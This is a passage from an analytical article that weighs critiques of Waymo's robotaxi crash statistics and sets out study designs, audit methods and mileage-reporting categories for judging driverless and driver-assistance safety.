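Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objected that Waymo controls what it releases and said, "We don't have the raw data." Waymo replied that it publishes crash and location datasets. IIHS has since done an outside analysis, but it used Waymo's mileage figures. For a mileage error to erase the 82% reduction in injury crashes, Waymo would have to have driven about 48 million miles instead of 271 million, and an error that large would be hard to hide.

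Liu also pointed out that Waymo drives mostly on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. Waymo's benchmark partly addresses this by leaving out freeways and adjusting for location, but it doesn't match speed limits directly. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, although the limit was unknown for nearly a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. The results don't extend to freeways. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that Waymo had suspended freeway service and recalled thousands of cars after some drove through construction zones at speed.

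Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated that Waymo had a higher death rate than American drivers. Waymo had been involved in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either, while Americans drive about 80 million miles per death. But this compares Waymo vehicles involved in fatal crashes with national deaths. In IIHS's data for Waymo's cities, 4,895 human drivers were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.8 per 127 million miles, so Waymo's two is close to average.

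Raifman and Waymo agree that Waymo's mileage is too low to show whether it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, as the RAND calculation would suggest. By June 2026 Waymo had counted three crashes with a serious injury or death, so at most three were fatal. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same distance, but a fleet with the average human rate would still have three or fewer about 15% of the time. Koopman has estimated that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles.

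Koopman also told Zipper that Waymo's cars carry no passengers for about half of their California mileage, so fewer people can be hurt. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car is empty. The second point is persuasive because airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

IIHS's data allow a rough correction for Waymos that had no one inside. People were hurt, or may have been, in 15 of the 33 crashes involving an occupied Waymo, compared with 21 of all 64 crashes. If injuries had been as common across all 64 crashes as in those with an occupied Waymo, the 81% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS found would fall to about 74%.

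Koopman said the companies should "reset the odometer" after major software updates. Waymo answers that researchers commonly pool versions, and that it tests each major update before release. Outsiders can partly isolate recent performance by subtracting one release of the figures from the next. Waymo's earlier page covers 170.7 million miles to December 2025, and the later page adds about 101 million, including all the miles in Atlanta. The added miles had about 61 injury crashes, or 0.61 per million, compared with 0.71 before. The drop could be chance, but there is no sign of a recent deterioration.

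By the same subtraction, Waymo counted no crashes with a serious injury or death in the added miles, because both releases imply a total of three. Human drivers would have had about 20 in those added miles. The difference may be a real improvement, but Waymo lists a crash's status as unknown until it obtains the police report, so some recent serious crashes may be missing from the count. If ten more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction relative to human drivers would fall from 95% to 78%.

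Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, wants companies to disclose how much remote human workers assist their cars. Waymo's crash rate already reflects any help its workers gave, so that help doesn't undermine the claim that the service as a whole crashes less often. But the amount of help matters for predicting what would happen with fewer helpers per car, or when many cars need help at once. Many Waymos froze at intersections during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025.

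Zipper calculated that if automated cars were 20% safer per mile but increased total driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4% (0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04). Waymo replied that, with a crash reduction of over 80%, it would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes. This understates Waymo's case, because at one-fifth of the human crash rate, robotaxis could drive nearly five times the miles they replaced before crashes rose. But a robotaxi trip taken instead of a train ride replaces no driving, so it adds risk even if the car is very safe.

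Zipper was right about deaths and about companies with little public data, but too cautious about Waymo's injury crashes on city streets, where the evidence was already good and has since improved. The result applies only to Waymo. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed much more often per mile than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, while Waymo's crashed slightly less often.

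### Why driver assistance needs a different comparison

Waymo's method wouldn't be enough to judge FSD or openpilot, even if Tesla and comma.ai published the same data. A robotaxi drives every mile of its trips, but the owner of a Level 2 car chooses which miles to drive with the system on. A judgement should compare what happened on those miles with what would have happened to the same driver, in the same car and on the same road, if the system had been available but off. Nobody can observe both outcomes, so researchers have to find or create a good substitute for the missing one.

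Comparing cars with FSD on and off, as Koopman recommends, isn't enough if owners switch it off in difficult conditions. The comparison also leaves open whether having the system changes an owner's total number of crashes. The system could affect that number even while switched off, for example if drivers get out of practice, and it could encourage people to make trips they would otherwise be too tired to make.

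**Randomly assigning access** would be the best way to answer the broader question. A company could choose half of its eligible owners by lottery, give them the system free for three months, and count every crash in both groups, whether or not the system was on. The lottery would spread careful drivers, bad weather and difficult roads evenly between the groups. Tesla has already given owners free trials, so the study need not expose them to more risk than those trials did.

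The study would have to be large, because owners use the system for only some of their driving. Suppose manual driving produces 0.5 major collisions per million miles, the system halves that rate, and owners use it for 30% of their miles on roads of average risk. Their overall rate falls by 15%, to 0.425. If r₀ and r₁ are the rates without and with access, each group must drive:

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (r₀ + r₁) / (r₀ − r₁)²

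This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference with 95% confidence, while allowing for the possibility that the system increases crashes. Each group would need about 1.3 billion miles, or 430,000 cars driving 1,000 miles a month for three months. That might be possible for Tesla, which has about 2.9 million equipped cars in the US. Comma.ai had 10,000 users, far too few for this trial, but it could run a smaller one that measured hard braking or driver attention.

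**A staged roll-out** is easier to arrange, because companies often release software in waves. Suppose major collisions fall from 0.50 to 0.40 per million miles among cars that get the system in March, and from 0.50 to 0.45 among cars still waiting for it. Better weather probably explains the fall in the second group, so the best estimate of the system's effect is a reduction of 0.05, not 0.10. The company must choose the order at random, so Tesla's decision to give FSD Beta to "safer drivers" first would have spoiled the comparison.

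A **matched-trip comparison** uses records that a company already has. Analysts compare a drive with the system on to a drive with it off by the same owner, in the same car, on the same road and in similar conditions. They should classify the whole trip by whether the system was on at the start. Otherwise, a crash that happens after the driver takes over from the system could be counted as a manual-driving crash.

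A related method compares crashes with the same drivers' earlier trips past the same place at the same hour. If the system was on in 30% of the crashes and 50% of the earlier trips, the odds ratio is (0.3/0.7) / (0.5/0.5), or 0.43, which suggests a crash was about 57% less likely with the system on. Neither method can fully account for an owner who turns the system off because something already looks dangerous.

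**Insurance claims** include many crashes that are never reported to the police or the manufacturer. Analysts can compare claims for the same model with and without the system, adjusting for the driver's age and location. But insurers usually know only that a car has the system, not whether it was on during the crash, and buyers who pay for driver assistance may differ from those who don't.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), IIHS's sister organisation, specialises in this kind of data. Research by the two organisations found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, and Koopman notes that IIHS considers it a convenience feature, not a safety feature. Anyone claiming a large benefit therefore bears the burden of proof, but the findings don't rule out a small one. If 10% of owners' crashes happen where they use the system, and it prevents half of those, total claims fall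 by 5%. Other differences between cars and buyers could easily hide a drop that small.

Koopman also cites Teslas' unremarkable insurance losses as evidence against FSD's supposed benefits. That is weak evidence, because losses for a whole model reflect its power, its repair costs and its owners as well as FSD.

### What an audit would involve

An auditor checking a published crash rate needs the original records, including vehicle logs, odometer readings and crash alerts, as well as the code that turns them into statistics. A spreadsheet of totals isn't enough, because the company has already decided what to leave out.

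Comparing the company's crashes with an outside list, such as police records, gives an estimate of the true total even if both lists are incomplete:

estimated total = crashes on the company's list × crashes on the outside list / crashes on both

If the company lists 80 crashes, outside records list 50, and 45 appear on both, the estimated total is about 89. The two lists together contain 85, so about four crashes are probably missing from both. The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make a crash more likely to appear on the other. This assumption often fails when severe crashes are included, so the auditor should do the calculation separately for each level of severity.

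Mileage also needs to be audited. An auditor could compare the claimed total for a sample of cars with odometer readings from service visits, then check from the logs how many of those miles the system drove.

Next, the auditor should recalculate the rates from scratch and try other reasonable choices, such as a 30-second attribution window or a different human baseline. The auditor should say so if a safety benefit appears with only one set of choices. Finally, the auditor should publish the results, including the scope of the work and any disagreement with the company. RDW's review of FSD does not meet this last requirement because it is sealed.

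TÜV SÜD, a German firm that assesses regulatory and safety compliance, audited Waymo's remote assistance programme and concluded that it followed industry best practice. That conclusion doesn't verify Waymo's mileage or crash counts. Waymo cited the audit in reply to Zipper's article of 6 January 2026. Six days after the article appeared, a remote worker wrongly told a Waymo in Austin that a school bus had no active signals. One mistake doesn't discredit the audit, but it shows why a sound process can't replace a record of results.

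Process audits are still useful, especially before a company has driven enough miles to measure its crash rate. Waymo uses a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptable, to decide whether new software is ready. It says its crash comparisons check those decisions afterwards and don't themselves establish that the cars are safe enough. An outside reviewer could examine the safety case before release, and a data auditor could later check whether its predictions came true.

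### The mileage that companies should report

Federal rules may soon cover more of this evidence for driverless cars. NHTSA plans to define "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and ways to test them, and officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends. In September 2026, the US Department of Transportation promised in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* that these would be the first such safety standards. NHTSA also intends to choose measures for tracking safety outcomes, and a mileage requirement would fit naturally there.

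Competency tests could work like a driving exam and identify a car that doesn't respond correctly to a school bus. They can't measure how often the car crashes in ordinary use, and the plan doesn't cover Level 2 systems.

Teoh and colleagues recommend that companies report mileage every month, broken down by location and by whether a human was supervising. They warn that reading crash narratives one by one will become impractical as fleets grow. Mileage reports for driver-assistance systems need more detail, because car owners choose when to use these systems.

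Companies should report mileage for combinations of these categories as well as a total for each one. If a fleet drives 40% of its miles at night and 10% in rain, nobody can tell from those totals how many it drives on rainy nights, when the risk may be highest. Companies don't need to publish individual trips, and could merge categories that contain very few cars. They should classify crashes the same way, so that the crashes in each category can be compared with the miles driven in it.

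| Minimum mileage to report | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Total miles by month and area | The fleet has a lower crash rate than local human drivers |
| Miles by engagement state: driverless, supervised, available but off, or unavailable | The system has a lower crash rate than the same cars driven manually |
| Miles by software version | An update made the system safer, or at least no worse |
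| Miles by road type and speed limit | The benefit isn't just a result of more highway driving |
| Miles by light, weather and traffic | The benefit isn't just a result of easier conditions |
| Miles by vehicle model and hardware | The benefit comes from the system, not from a newer car |
| Robotaxi miles with and without passengers | Passengers, and not only other road users, face a lower risk of injury |
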